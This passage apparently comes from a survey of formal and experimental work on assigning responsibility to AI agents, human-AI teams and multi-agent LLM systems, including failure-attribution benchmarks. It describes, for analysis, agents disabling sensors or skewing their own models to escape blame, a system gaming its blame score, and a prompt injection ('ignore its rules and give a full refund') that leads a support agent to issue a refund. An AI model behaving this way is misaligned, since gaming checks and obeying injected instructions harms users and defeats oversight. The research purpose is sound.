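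Dividing responsibility into shares can bring the problem back. If none of 20 robots goes, each has a Shapley share of 1/20. Suppose a rescue lowers a robot's utility by 1 and λ is 10. A robot on its own would face a penalty of 10 for staying, so it would go. Each of the 20 faces a penalty of only 0.5, so it is an equilibrium for them all to stay and let the swimmer drown, which is the bystander effect. This wouldn't happen if each robot's penalty depended on P, because a robot that expected all the others to stay would then be fully blameworthy for staying too, however many others there were.

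**Avoiding knowledge and giving up options.** The plant robot that waters in the evening whatever the weather has no excuse, because it could have checked whether it had rained. Without a rain sensor, it would have an excuse, because it could not have followed the better strategy. A robot that wants to avoid inexcusable responsibility could therefore turn off its sensor at dawn. This gives it an excuse only if the model starts after dawn. If the model starts earlier, the robot still has no excuse, because leaving the sensor on and using it succeeds in all the same cases and in one more.

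The same applies to anything an agent can do to reduce its own options. Anna is responsible for more when she could have done more, so she could reduce her responsibility by leaving the key to the bins at the depot. An agent could even arrange for a second machine to do some harm if the agent doesn't do it, and then point out that holding back would not have prevented the harm. In each case the remedy is to start the model before the agent gives up the option. This is hard to guarantee, since a designer can't foresee every way an agent might limit itself.

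The description of the environment is another weak point. If rain is certain in the robot's description, never watering the plant doesn't make the robot responsible for the plant being dry, because under that description the plant can't be dry. An agent that writes its own description, or learns it from data it chooses, could excuse itself by assuming that things will turn out well.

**Making harm more likely.** The second assassin in Beckers's bomb example can lower Q by making the explosion certain. Under strategic definitions, he has no excuse for this. He is actively responsible if he turns on his switch, because that guarantees an explosion, while leaving it off prevents one if the first assassin does the same. But the best-effort rule ignores probabilities, so it can also lead an agent to make harm more likely. Suppose the plant that needs water exactly once is in a desert, where there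 is a 0.01 chance of a single shower during the day and otherwise no rain. Never watering fails with probability 0.99, and watering in the morning fails with probability 0.01. Both strategies are best-effort, because each succeeds in a case where the other fails. The robot can therefore let the plant dry out and still have an excuse, although its degree of blameworthiness for doing so, ignoring costs, is 0.98.

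De Giacomo and colleagues assume that the agent knows only how the environment could behave, not how likely each behavior is. Their rule is reasonable for such an agent, but not for one that has probabilities, such as those in a weather forecast. That agent could instead use a risk threshold, as in *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games*. A threshold also makes anticipation easier, because the agent doesn't have to consider whether the outcome will occur.

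Minimising P rules out all four kinds of behaviour if the probabilities are sound and the model starts early enough. But an agent that minimises P is only trying to make harm unlikely, and it needs no concept of responsibility to do that. The concept changes the agent's choice only when every option has the same P. In the firing squad, for example, Beckers's tie-breaker gives a marksman a reason to hold fire that minimising P does not.

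## Applying the definitions to people and machines together

The definitions so far apply the same rules to snipers, factories and driverless cars. Many people would object that an AI system can't be responsible for anything, and that we can only ask which human to hold responsible. This objection doesn't matter when a machine is choosing its actions, because a measure of responsibility can guide its choices whether or not it could ever deserve blame. But an investigator judging an accident that involves both a person and a machine has to address the objection.

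### Whether an AI system can meet the conditions

Beckers assumes that a system controls whatever it does when its program runs correctly. If so, the control condition excludes very little. It excludes a car that brakes because of a short circuit, but not the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin or a language model that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, since both run their programs correctly.

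Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, start from a more demanding idea of responsibility, under which a responsible agent deserves praise or blame for the attitude its conduct reveals. They still find only one serious obstacle for machines. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A responsible agent needs control over its action and awareness of certain facts about it.
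2. Control means being able to detect moral reasons and respond to them, and AI systems can do both.
3. Awareness means having beliefs that are available to guide action, and AI systems can have those too.
4. The agent must be aware of the action's consequences, of its alternatives, of whether the action is right or wrong, and of the fact that it is performing the action itself.
5. AI systems can represent consequences, alternatives, and right and wrong.
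6. To be aware that it is performing the action itself, an agent needs first-person thoughts, the kind that people express with "I".
7. Nobody has established what a system needs in order to have first-person thoughts.

They conclude that whether an AI system can be responsible depends on the correct theory of first-person thought.

In support of the second premise, they point out that a rescue robot would need no special sensor for people in need, since humans also lack one and recognise a drowning person from the shouting and waving. Control does not require conscious deliberation either, since someone who jumps in after a drowning child without thinking still responds to a reason.

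The third premise is more controversial. The philosopher John Searle held that only conscious beings have genuine representations, and that a machine's states have meaning only because its makers give them meaning. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that most current theories explain representation by what a state does, such as tracking something in the world and guiding behaviour. They also argue that responsibility requires access to information, not subjective experience. A distracted driver who gets home safely has used information about traffic and pedestrians without attending to it, but would still have been responsible if they had hit someone.

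Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller illustrate the sixth premise with Marta, who has COVID-19. A new test turns an infected person's nose a different colour, but Marta misreads the result in the mirror because the light is poor, and she goes to the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If Marta doesn't realise that she is the Marta in question, she knows that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19 but not that she herself is, and they think she isn't responsible. A delivery robot could similarly learn from a shared map that robot 7 is blocking a fire exit without registering that it is robot 7.

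Ordinary information can't fill this gap. Suppose the robots C3PO and R2D2 both know every fact about their surroundings, including that R2D2 is beeping and C3PO is talking. Neither can deduce from those facts which robot it is.

The formal definitions assume this kind of knowledge. An agent's epistemic state includes the probability of an outcome if the agent itself performs an action, so someone must already have marked one variable in the model as the agent's own. An engineer can do this by connecting that variable to the robot's motors. Marta's excuse then needs no extra condition, because she assigns a low probability to infecting anyone if she goes out. But Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller deny that attaching a special variable or name to a system is enough for first-person thought, so a machine could satisfy Beckers's definition but not theirs.

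Some philosophers explain first-person thought in terms of consciousness. If they are right, nobody can currently say whether a machine could be responsible. Sebastián's theory bases first-person thought on self-maintenance, which means acting to preserve the conditions for one's own existence, and he and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do that. Awkwardly, on this theory a system that worked to keep itself running would be a better candidate for responsibility than one that did nothing to avoid being switched off. Other philosophers deny that first-person thoughts are a special kind of thought, which would remove this obstacle to machine responsibility.

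Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller also answer two other objections to the idea that machines could be responsible. The first is that a system's designers are the real source of its decisions. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that sceptics say much the same about people, who may not be the ultimate source of their decisions either, and that designers don't fully determine what some systems do. The second objection is that machines don't understand why wrong actions are wrong, and so can't express anything moral through their actions. The philosopher behind this idea compares the moral meaning of conduct to the meaning of a sentence, and Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already hold an intelligible conversation. This is their weakest reply, because a system that talks fluently about promises may still not grasp why keeping one matters.

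### Whether learning machines leave nobody responsible

If AI systems can't be responsible for what they do, perhaps nobody is. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create this "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But a machine that changes its own rules in response to experience may do things that neither could have predicted or prevented. Matthias concluded that holding either of them responsible would be unjust, because nobody has enough control over the machine.

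Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller agree that programmers often don't know which rules a learning system follows, but they don't think this excuses programmers completely. It is enough for an agent to know that an action creates a significant risk of harming others, even if the agent doesn't foresee the particular harm.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure works the same way. Suppose a company deploys a learning delivery robot that it thinks has a 0.02 chance of injuring someone within a year, when it thinks a simpler robot would have a 0.005 chance. Ignoring costs, the company's degree of blameworthiness for an injury is 0.015. This holds even though the company can't predict what the learning robot will do on any given day, because the measure compares deploying one robot with deploying the other. If the learning robot were the safer of the two, the degree would be 0 and an injury might be nobody's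 fault, as with many accidents that involve no machine.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of responsibility that doesn't depend on fault. In its main example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. The agent deals with dozens of messages an hour, so she can't check each one without losing the benefit of having it. Instead she sets its rules, values and limits in advance and specifies when it must consult her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the instructions. Because she had this opportunity to take precautions, she is *answerable* for what the agent does even if she did nothing wrong.

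They also distinguish four places where such an arrangement can fail: specifying the instructions, translating them into something the system can use, the system's compliance with them, and inspecting the results. If the agent sends unpublished results to a journalist, its owner may have forgotten to mention confidentiality, or the system may have ignored a clear rule. She has to answer for the leak in both cases, but she made the mistake only in the first.

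Being answerable in this sense resembles a captain's responsibility for a ship. Somebody has to account for the harm, but that doesn't show that anybody deserves blame for it, which is what Matthias doubted. The answer based on risk does address blame, but it justifies very little blame when the risk looked small.

### Errors by a person and an AI system together

In many workplaces an AI system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a human. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, adapt Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure to this arrangement. They first judge the decision to use the system at all. Let a be the policy of using it with human help, and a′ the policy of leaving every decision to the human. The degree of blameworthiness for wrong decisions is:

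DB(a, a′) = γ × max(0, P(wrong decision under a) − P(wrong decision under a′))

The factor γ, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, reduces the blame to reflect the time or money the system saves. Qi and colleagues don't specify how to calculate γ. If a hospital saves its doctors' time by letting a program read X-rays, the hospital is to blame for any rise in errors, but its blame is reduced by an unspecified amount to reflect the time saved.

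To assign responsibility for a single error, they ask whether the human working alone would have made the same mistake, and whether the system had flagged the case for human attention:

| | System flagged the case | System decided alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone would have made the same error | Human | System and designers of the flagging rule |
| Human alone would have been right | System and designers | System and designers |

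The top-right entry is surprising, because flagging the case would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues justify it by replacing the real probabilities with those a responsible AI system should use. By that standard, a system should always take into account that a human might help. This resembles judging a doctor by what he should have known. The standard is often unnecessary, because a system that estimates that it is unsure and that the human is usually more accurate should already expect flagging to reduce the risk of error. Before the decision, it has no way to determine that the human would also be wrong in this case. The standard makes a difference when a system is overconfident and so expects no benefit from flagging.

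The left-hand column also has problems. In the top row, the human is responsible for an error that Qi and colleagues describe as beyond both parties' abilities. If she could have done nothing to make the error less likely, her degree of blameworthiness under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is 0. In the bottom row, the human would have been right without the system but got the case wrong after seeing its output. She made the final decision, yet the rule assigns her no responsibility for trusting a bad suggestion over her own judgement.

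Qi and colleagues tried their framework on two tasks. The first was grading essays by American eighth-graders about the effects of computers on society. Two human raters had scored each essay from 1 to 6, and the final grade was normally the sum of the two scores. The researchers replaced one rater with GPT-4 and compared the new totals with the true grades, using a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.478, so they gave the system a degree of blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478 = 0.522.

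That figure is a measure of agreement rather than a probability, so it doesn't come from their formula, which compares two probabilities of error. They also report no separate result for human raters alone. The figure also doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from GPT-4's errors and how much was the kind of difference that also arises between two careful teachers.

The second task was detecting pneumonia in a set of 5,863 chest X-rays. No doctor took part. A small neural network played the AI system, and a stronger one, ResNet-18, played the human. The small network estimated the probability of pneumonia, decided alone if this was very high or very low, and otherwise passed the image on. Using it reduced the F1-score, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.896 to 0.831. Qi and colleagues treat this drop of 0.065 as the degree of blameworthiness,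 although it isn't a difference in probabilities either. They then sorted the errors:

| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| "Human" would also have been wrong; flagged | 2 | "Human" |
| "Human" would also have been wrong; not flagged | 83 | System and designers |
| "Human" would have been right | 73 | System and designers |

The system and its designers are therefore responsible for 156 of the 158 errors. Flagging would have prevented 73 of these. The system and its designers are responsible for the other 83 because the system did not do what it should have done, even though flagging would not have prevented those errors.

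The rule also lets designers escape responsibility. They choose the thresholds that determine which images the system passes on, and if they set those thresholds so that the system flags everything, no error can count as unflagged. The human then becomes responsible for every mistake she would have made alone, however many images she has to read in a day. A better rule would also judge the choice of thresholds and account for how much accuracy a tired reader loses. Qi and colleagues name the designers and the system together but don't divide responsibility between them.

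### How people judge humans and AI systems

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on whom people blame in such cases, with British and American participants. In every version of the story, someone hacks accounts at a fictional bank, causing large losses. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen them. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

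In the first experiment, with 50 participants, a user called Henry Brown asked an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decided by itself to hack the bank. Participants gave the system an average of 80 for causing the losses and Brown 42. The second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied how much the system decided:

| Who decided what | AI system: cause | User: cause | AI system: blame | User: blame |
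|---|---|---|---|---|
| User set the goal and the means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User set the goal, AI system chose the means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI system chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Most of the responsibility moved to the AI system once it chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. In that version, Brown only told the system about his political plans, and it decided for itself that money would increase its influence. He had no reason to expect a theft, so his degree of blameworthiness under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition would be about 0, but participants rated his blame at 49 out of 100.

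The third experiment, for which Carro and Lagnado recruited 160 people, swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Comparing the results with those of the second experiment shows how people judged a human and an AI system for doing the same thing:

| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
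| Hacked the bank as instructed | 87 | 47 |
| Chose to hack the bank when asked only to make money | 94 | 74 |

Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think of a human as free to refuse an instruction and of an AI system as more or less compelled to follow it. The formal definitions do not include this difference, so a human and a machine with the same options, beliefs and costs get the same degree of responsibility.

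Two further experiments added parties to the story. In one, the developer had either discovered in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway, or skipped the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause, rating it about 78 when it had ignored its test results. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but left the AI system's largely unchanged. In the other experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, although his actions were the same.

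Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results "run counter to the so-called responsibility gap", because people still hold humans responsible when an autonomous system does the harm. The results do show that people are likely to find a human to blame. But Matthias claimed that blaming those humans would be unjust, and a survey can't show whether it is. The experiments also used only one story, about a serious crime, and people may judge other cases, such as a misread X-ray, differently.

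### Whether the formal measures predict people's judgements

Beckers says his degree of responsibility explains a pattern in how people judge typical and atypical actions. When an outcome requires both agents to act, people hold the one who rarely acts that way more responsible. When either agent's action would have been enough, they hold the one who usually acts that way more responsible.

Suppose one agent acts nine times in ten and the other one time in ten, each knows the other's habits, and this time both act. Beckers's formula, which adds the increase in the probability of the outcome to α times the increase in the probability of causing it, gives:

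| Agent | Both were needed | Either was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Usually acts, and gives the other a 0.1 chance of acting | 0.1 + 0.1α | 0.9 + α |
| Rarely acts, and gives the other a 0.9 chance of acting | 0.9 + 0.9α | 0.1 + α |

If the harm required both agents to act, the one who rarely acts could expect his action to complete it, since his partner was almost sure to act. If either agent's action was enough, he could expect the harm to happen even if he did nothing.

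In *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, Kirfel and Lagnado (2018) tested both situations with 453 participants. Two drivers, Tom and Ben, park in a market square on a Friday and prevent a lorry from making a delivery. In one version the lorry needs only one of the two spaces, so it is blocked only if both drivers park there. In the other it needs both spaces, so either driver is enough to block it. Tom has parked there all week, and Ben either has too or is there for the first time. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far each driver caused the problem.

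When both drivers were needed and both knew about the delivery, participants rated newcomer Ben at 6.1 and Tom at 4.9. When neither knew about it, the ratings didn't differ significantly. Beckers's measure fits both results, because drivers who don't know about the lorry see no risk in parking and so have a degree of 0. When either driver was enough, participants rated Tom higher than Ben, as the measure predicts, but only by half a point (6.7 to 6.2). The difference wasn't statistically significant among participants who judged drivers who knew about the delivery.

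A second experiment, with 735 participants, made the delivery unpredictable, with the lorry coming either once every nine days or once every four weeks. How often a driver parked there no longer made a significant difference. Beckers's measure can explain this too, because if the lorry has at most a one in nine chance of coming, every degree in the table shrinks to a ninth of its value or less, and so do the differences between them.

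Another result fits the definitions less well. In the first experiment, participants gave higher ratings overall when either driver was enough (6.5) than when both were needed (5.3). Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility gives the opposite order, with 1/2 for each driver in the first case and 1 in the second. Using the probabilities in the table, and averaged over the versions with one and two regular drivers, Beckers's measure matches the participants' order only if α is above about 1.3. Causing an outcome would then count for more than making it likely, the reverse of the priority he argues for.

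Later experiments support his emphasis on what agents know. In *I know what you did last summer (and how often)* (Kirfel and Lagnado, 2019), two office workers cause a power cut by using two coffee machines or two microwaves on the same day. One rarely uses the machine and the other uses it regularly. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the rare user at 5.5 as a cause and the regular user at 4.5. They also thought the rare user was much more likely to have known what the other would do. When the two worked on different floors and had never met, the difference in causal ratings disappeared. *Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states* (Kirfel and Lagnado, 2021), which Beckers cites, found the same in further experiments where the outcome required both agents.

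However, participants in these experiments judged who *caused* the outcome, not who was responsible for it. Most definitions of cause, including CNESS, don't depend on what agents believe. If ordinary judgements of cause do, they are closer to Beckers's whole definition of responsibility than to its causal condition, so researchers can't easily use them to test the definition's two parts separately.

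People also respond to things that his measure leaves out, such as how stable a causal link is. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* describes experiments about imaginary lizard-like creatures that get sore antennas from eating a plant. When the strength of the effect depended on whether the creatures drank fresh or salty water, people were less willing to call the plant a cause, even though its average effect was the same. Beckers acknowledges that stability seems to matter separately and suggests adding it.

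People also consider whether an agent wanted to know the risks. According to *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility*, people more often hold an ignorant agent responsible if it had an opportunity to find out what its action would do. This agrees with judging a doctor by what he should have known. But people are more lenient towards agents who wanted to find out for the sake of others, even if they never found out. The formal measures would not distinguish a doctor who meant to read the warnings from one who didn't care about them.

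### Different rules for the human and the machine

Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024), in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, studied a series of decisions by a human and an AI system with the same goal. In their experiment, Jane and her AI driving assistant share a car that must cross an 8-by-8 grid of streets to get her to work on time. Jane knows which roads are closed, the assistant knows which traffic spots are congested, and neither knows about accidents. At some point the assistant asks Jane who should drive the rest of the way. Fifty participants watched 16 journeys, in all of which she arrived late, and rated how responsible Jane and the assistant were from 0 to 100.

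The journeys came in pairs that differed only in the traffic on the route not taken. In one journey of each pair, Jane would have arrived on time if she had decided differently, and in the other she would have been late anyway. Participants held her about 6.5 points more responsible when a different decision would have worked, though plausible values ranged from slightly below 0 to almost 14. Jane couldn't have known about the traffic, so a measure based on her beliefs would score both journeys the same. The small difference therefore gives such measures some support. Participants also held her more responsible when her decision was bad given what she knew.

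The researchers then tried to predict the ratings with a model. For Jane, it combined how much one would have expected her to decide differently with how likely a different decision was to succeed. Its predictions correlated at 0.83 with her average ratings, compared with 0.38 for a simpler model that used only how long she had driven. For the assistant, the simpler model did better, at 0.96 compared with 0.64. People seem to have judged Jane by what she could have done and the assistant by how much it did, although the assistant's ratings varied little between journeys.

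The averages hide large differences between participants. Time spent driving was the best predictor for 21 of the 50, and the full model was best for only 3. So a formal measure can match the average judgement of a group without describing how most of its members think.

A 2022 framework by Matija Franklin and colleagues lists nine factors in judging the responsibility of artificial agents: causality, role, knowledge, objective foreseeability, capability, intent, desire, autonomy and character. Qi and colleagues note that it contains no mathematics. The formal definitions cover most of these factors. They represent knowledge by an agent's probabilities, objective foreseeability by the probabilities it should have had, capability by its available actions, and desire by its utility function. Role and character have no clear counterpart, and Beckers assumes that a working program has whatever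 autonomy responsibility requires. That assumption matters because participants in Carro and Lagnado's first experiment mentioned autonomy in 20% of their explanations.

### When a definition and people's judgements disagree

Such disagreements matter even if a definition is supposed to show how people ought to judge, because the arguments for these definitions depend heavily on intuitions. Beckers rejects one rival because it implies that a firing squad isn't responsible, and another because it implies the same about an obedient gang. Someone who relies on people's reactions to snipers needs a reason to ignore their reactions to AI systems.

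There is sometimes good reason for a definition to differ from people's judgements. Participants rated the user who asked an AI system for money as half as much of a cause when the story described the system as two components. His action, knowledge and alternatives were the same in both versions, so it is hard to see why his responsibility should differ. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure would stay the same, because splitting the system in two doesn't affect the probability that his request leads to a theft. This disagreement counts against the participants' judgement. One could check by showing the same participants both descriptions and seeing whether they still wanted to rate him differently.

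The lower blame for AI systems that follow orders is harder to dismiss. It may be a prejudice about machines, but it may also reflect a reasonable belief that a human could have refused and the system could not. If the system really couldn't refuse, the mistake would be in a formal model that included that option, rather than in the definition. Without the option, the system's degree of responsibility would be 0 as well. If the system could have refused, people's leniency would need some other defence.

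The choice of definition also depends on its purpose. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so a court might reasonably avoid a measure that most people would find bizarre. A machine that uses a measure to choose its actions has less reason to copy ordinary judgements. Participants in their study blamed the AI system less when the user had ordered the theft, so a system trained to keep its blame low by that standard could improve its score by getting users to order thefts explicitly, without preventing any.

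## Finding the responsible agent in teams of language models

Developers often split a task between several language-model agents. One might plan, another search the web and a third write code. When the team fails, someone has to work out which agent to fix. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team that had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. One agent ran a program that gave the right answer, Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer.

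The sniper and factory examples came with equations, but for a team of language models, an investigator has only a log of what the agents wrote. *Failure attribution* means using the log to identify the responsible agent and the step at which it went wrong. Logs average 156 steps in LongRCA, a collection of failed runs used in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026). Three experts hired for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) each needed about half an hour for runs that averaged 33 steps. Most researchers therefore try to have another language model identify the agent and step.

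### Causes in a sequence of decisions

The formal groundwork is older than these teams. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic extend actual causation to agents that act repeatedly in an environment with random events, each seeing only part of it. They turn such a process into a causal model by treating every random event as a hidden input with a fixed value. One can then change an action, keep the hidden inputs fixed, and work out how the run would have gone.

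Their definition depends on each agent's *information state*, which is everything the agent bases its decision on. Two examples show why. In the first, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and always uses the second if the water isn't poisoned yet. He poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Under the but-for test, the cause is the poisoning together with the later inaction, because both would have to change for the victim to live. HP holds the later inaction fixed, so the poisoning alone is a cause, which is the better answer.

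In the second example, HP does worse. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches the bodyguard and then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the poisoned wine fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so under HP the bodyguard's choice is a cause. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

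Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore split a but-for cause into two parts. A set of actions **A** is a cause of an outcome, under a contingency **W**, if:

1. **A** and **W** together form a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have avoided the outcome;
2. for each action in **A**, the agent would have had the same information state in the changed run as in the real one;
3. for each action in **W**, the agent would have had a different information state.

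The first assassin's later inaction belongs in **W**, because he held back only after seeing that the water was already poisoned. The first clause excludes the bodyguard's choice, because changing the second assassin's action is enough by itself.

They tested the definition on a card game between two teams of two. For one drawn game of five rounds, they found 19 combinations of a cause and a change that would have won the game. In half of the six-round games, where a team takes 12 actions, HP included in a cause at least two actions that belonged in **W**. Their program searched all the alternatives. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces this with a tree search that samples possible changes, then applies Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility to the causes it finds.

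The 2022 definition assumes that the investigator knows every agent's policy and every hidden input. With language models, nobody knows the hidden inputs, and the practical way to find out what an agent would have done is to run it again.

### Replaying the run

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this. Its method comes from work on how a learning system should credit its own actions for a reward, but it also treats a run as a causal model. In Shah's example, a customer sends a support agent a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and give a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund caused the harm, but the agent had decided to do it one step earlier.

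To find that step, the program does the following:

1. It records the run in enough detail to restore the exact state before each step, including the instructions, the available tools and all earlier messages.
2. It picks a step, keeps everything before it, and has the same model decide again from the same state.
3. It lets the run continue from there, with the model making every later decision afresh, and scores the outcome.
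4. It repeats this many times and compares the proportion of bad outcomes with the original result, giving a confidence interval for the difference.
5. After testing every step this way, it selects the *latest* one whose interval excludes zero. Shah calls this the point of commitment.

The last rule is necessary because repeating an early step also repeats everything after it. Suppose a run has three steps, only the second affects the outcome, and the model gets that step wrong half the time. Repeating either the first or the second step halves the failure rate, while repeating the third changes nothing. The first two steps have the same effect, but the rule correctly selects the second.

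When a failure requires two mistakes, singling out one step is misleading, so Shah also calculates Shapley values. The value of a set of steps is the probability of failure when those steps stay fixed and the model reruns the others. Suppose a search agent invents a fact in one run out of ten, a verifier misses an invented fact half the time, and both went wrong in this run.

| Steps kept as they were | Probability of failure |
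|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Search agent's | 0.5 |
| Verifier's | 0.1 |
| Both | 1 |

The search agent adds 0.45 if it comes first and 0.9 if it comes second, so its share is 0.675. The verifier's share is 0.275.

Unfortunately, these shares can shrink when an agent is less reliable. If the verifier missed nine invented facts out of ten, its share would fall to 0.055, because its mistake would be less of a departure from what it usually does. Mu and Najib's shares avoid this by comparing each agent with the best it could have done. If both agents could have worked perfectly, each would get 0.5, however unreliable it normally was.

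Repeating a decision has the same weakness, since it detects occasional errors better than consistent ones. If the support agent follows the hidden instruction every time, repeating its decision never changes the outcome, and the method finds no responsible step. Forcing a different action, which Shah's software also allows, would reveal the problem, but someone has to choose that action. According to Shah, *AgenTracer* takes this approach and substitutes a correct action. It trains a small model to attribute failures, using replayed runs and deliberately inserted errors.

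Shah tested the method on small artificial models with a planted cause of failure. In a three-step model, it correctly identified the middle step as decisive. In another model, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong, and the formula implies that each went wrong with probability 0.3. The correct shares are then 0.455 each, and the program estimated 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for an irrelevant step. The separate effects of repeating each step would have been 0.91 and 0.7, which add up to 1.61, although the true total is 0.91.

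Those tests confirm that the arithmetic works, but not that the method finds the right step in a real failure. In real use, the program can't issue a real refund a hundred times, so it needs imitation tools. Models hosted by a provider may answer the same prompt differently even with randomness turned off, and if another model scores the outcomes, its errors add noise. Computing Shapley values also takes many repetitions for each of many orders of steps. Because all later decisions are made afresh, the method estimates how often a new attempt would have gone better, whereas Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition requires determining what would have happened in that particular run.

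### Which step the benchmarks count as responsible

To score a method, researchers need failed runs in which somebody has marked the responsible step. Who&When, published in 2025, was the first benchmark of this kind and contains 184 runs. Guo and colleagues explain that it defines an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, with earlier steps unchanged and later ones free to adapt. This is a but-for test that replaces the mistaken action with the correct one. As with the two snipers, it therefore finds no decisive step if two agents independently make mistakes that are each enough to ruin the task.

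More often, several steps qualify. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows the benchmark's convention of choosing the earliest, whereas Shah's rule chooses the latest.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition for its benchmark, TraceElephant. The responsible step is the first one after which every feasible continuation of the run fails. This resembles active responsibility, where an agent's choice makes the outcome unavoidable.

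The definition is hard to apply literally to language models. The last agent in the presidents example could have written "Braintree" even though it had read "Quincy", so failure only became inevitable with the final answer. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering each agent's role. If a later agent has the job of checking for a mistake, they count the run as recoverable until that agent fails to do so. For example, when an agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it, they attribute the failure to the verifier.

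Applied to the search agent and the verifier, the rules give very different answers:

| Rule | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| But-for test | Both |
| Who&When: earliest decisive error | Search agent |
| TraceElephant: failure becomes inevitable, considering roles | Verifier |
| Shah's point of commitment | Verifier |
| Shah's Shapley shares | Search agent 0.675, verifier 0.275 |

The rule about roles brings back the kind of responsibility a ship's captain has, which Beckers left out of his definition. It helps a developer find out which safeguard failed. But it gives no reason to fix the agent that invents facts, and a developer could clear every other agent of responsibility by adding a verifier too weak to catch anything.

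Human experts also disagree. In and colleagues asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one illustration, a team of models wrote code for a problem, which an analyst would count as an error only if they thought the team should have searched the web first. Marking every contributing step leaves more room for disagreement than choosing one. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who had to choose one, agreed more, scoring 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

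The formal definitions predict some of this disagreement. If a drawn card game has 19 combinations of causes and remedies, a long conversation between agents may have many more. *ASCon* (2026) accounts for this by allowing several agents to be at fault, each with its own faulty steps and types of error.

### How accurate the methods are

Researchers usually report *step accuracy*, which is how often a method picks the marked step, and *agent accuracy*, which is how often it picks the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Agent accuracy is therefore easier to achieve.

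Besides natural failures, there are now large collections of artificial ones. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326, made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) use its text-based runs in *RecordRoute*. The table lists results with the newest first:

| Study | Failed runs | Help given | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, November 2026 | Who&When | Correct answer to the task | 69.6% | 46.7% |
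| Luo and colleagues, November 2026 | LongRCA | None | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Duan and colleagues, November 2026 | *Who&When Pro*, inserted errors | Labelled failures for training | 85.1% | 88.5% |
| Duan and colleagues, November 2026 | TraceElephant | Labelled failures for training | Not reported | 27.1% |
| Guo and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When | None | 64.1% | 46.7% |
| Guo and colleagues, October 2026 | Three systems from *Who&When Pro* | None | 69.5% | 67.6% |
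| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | TraceElephant | Correct answer and repeated runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| First methods, 2025 | Who&When | With and without the correct answer | 51–54% | About 14% |

For natural failures, the best accuracies here are 69.6% for identifying the responsible agent, with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 46.7% for identifying the step, with GLM-5.3-Flash. Step accuracy on Who&When has more than tripled since 2025, but a developer who relied on the best method would still start at the wrong step more than half the time.

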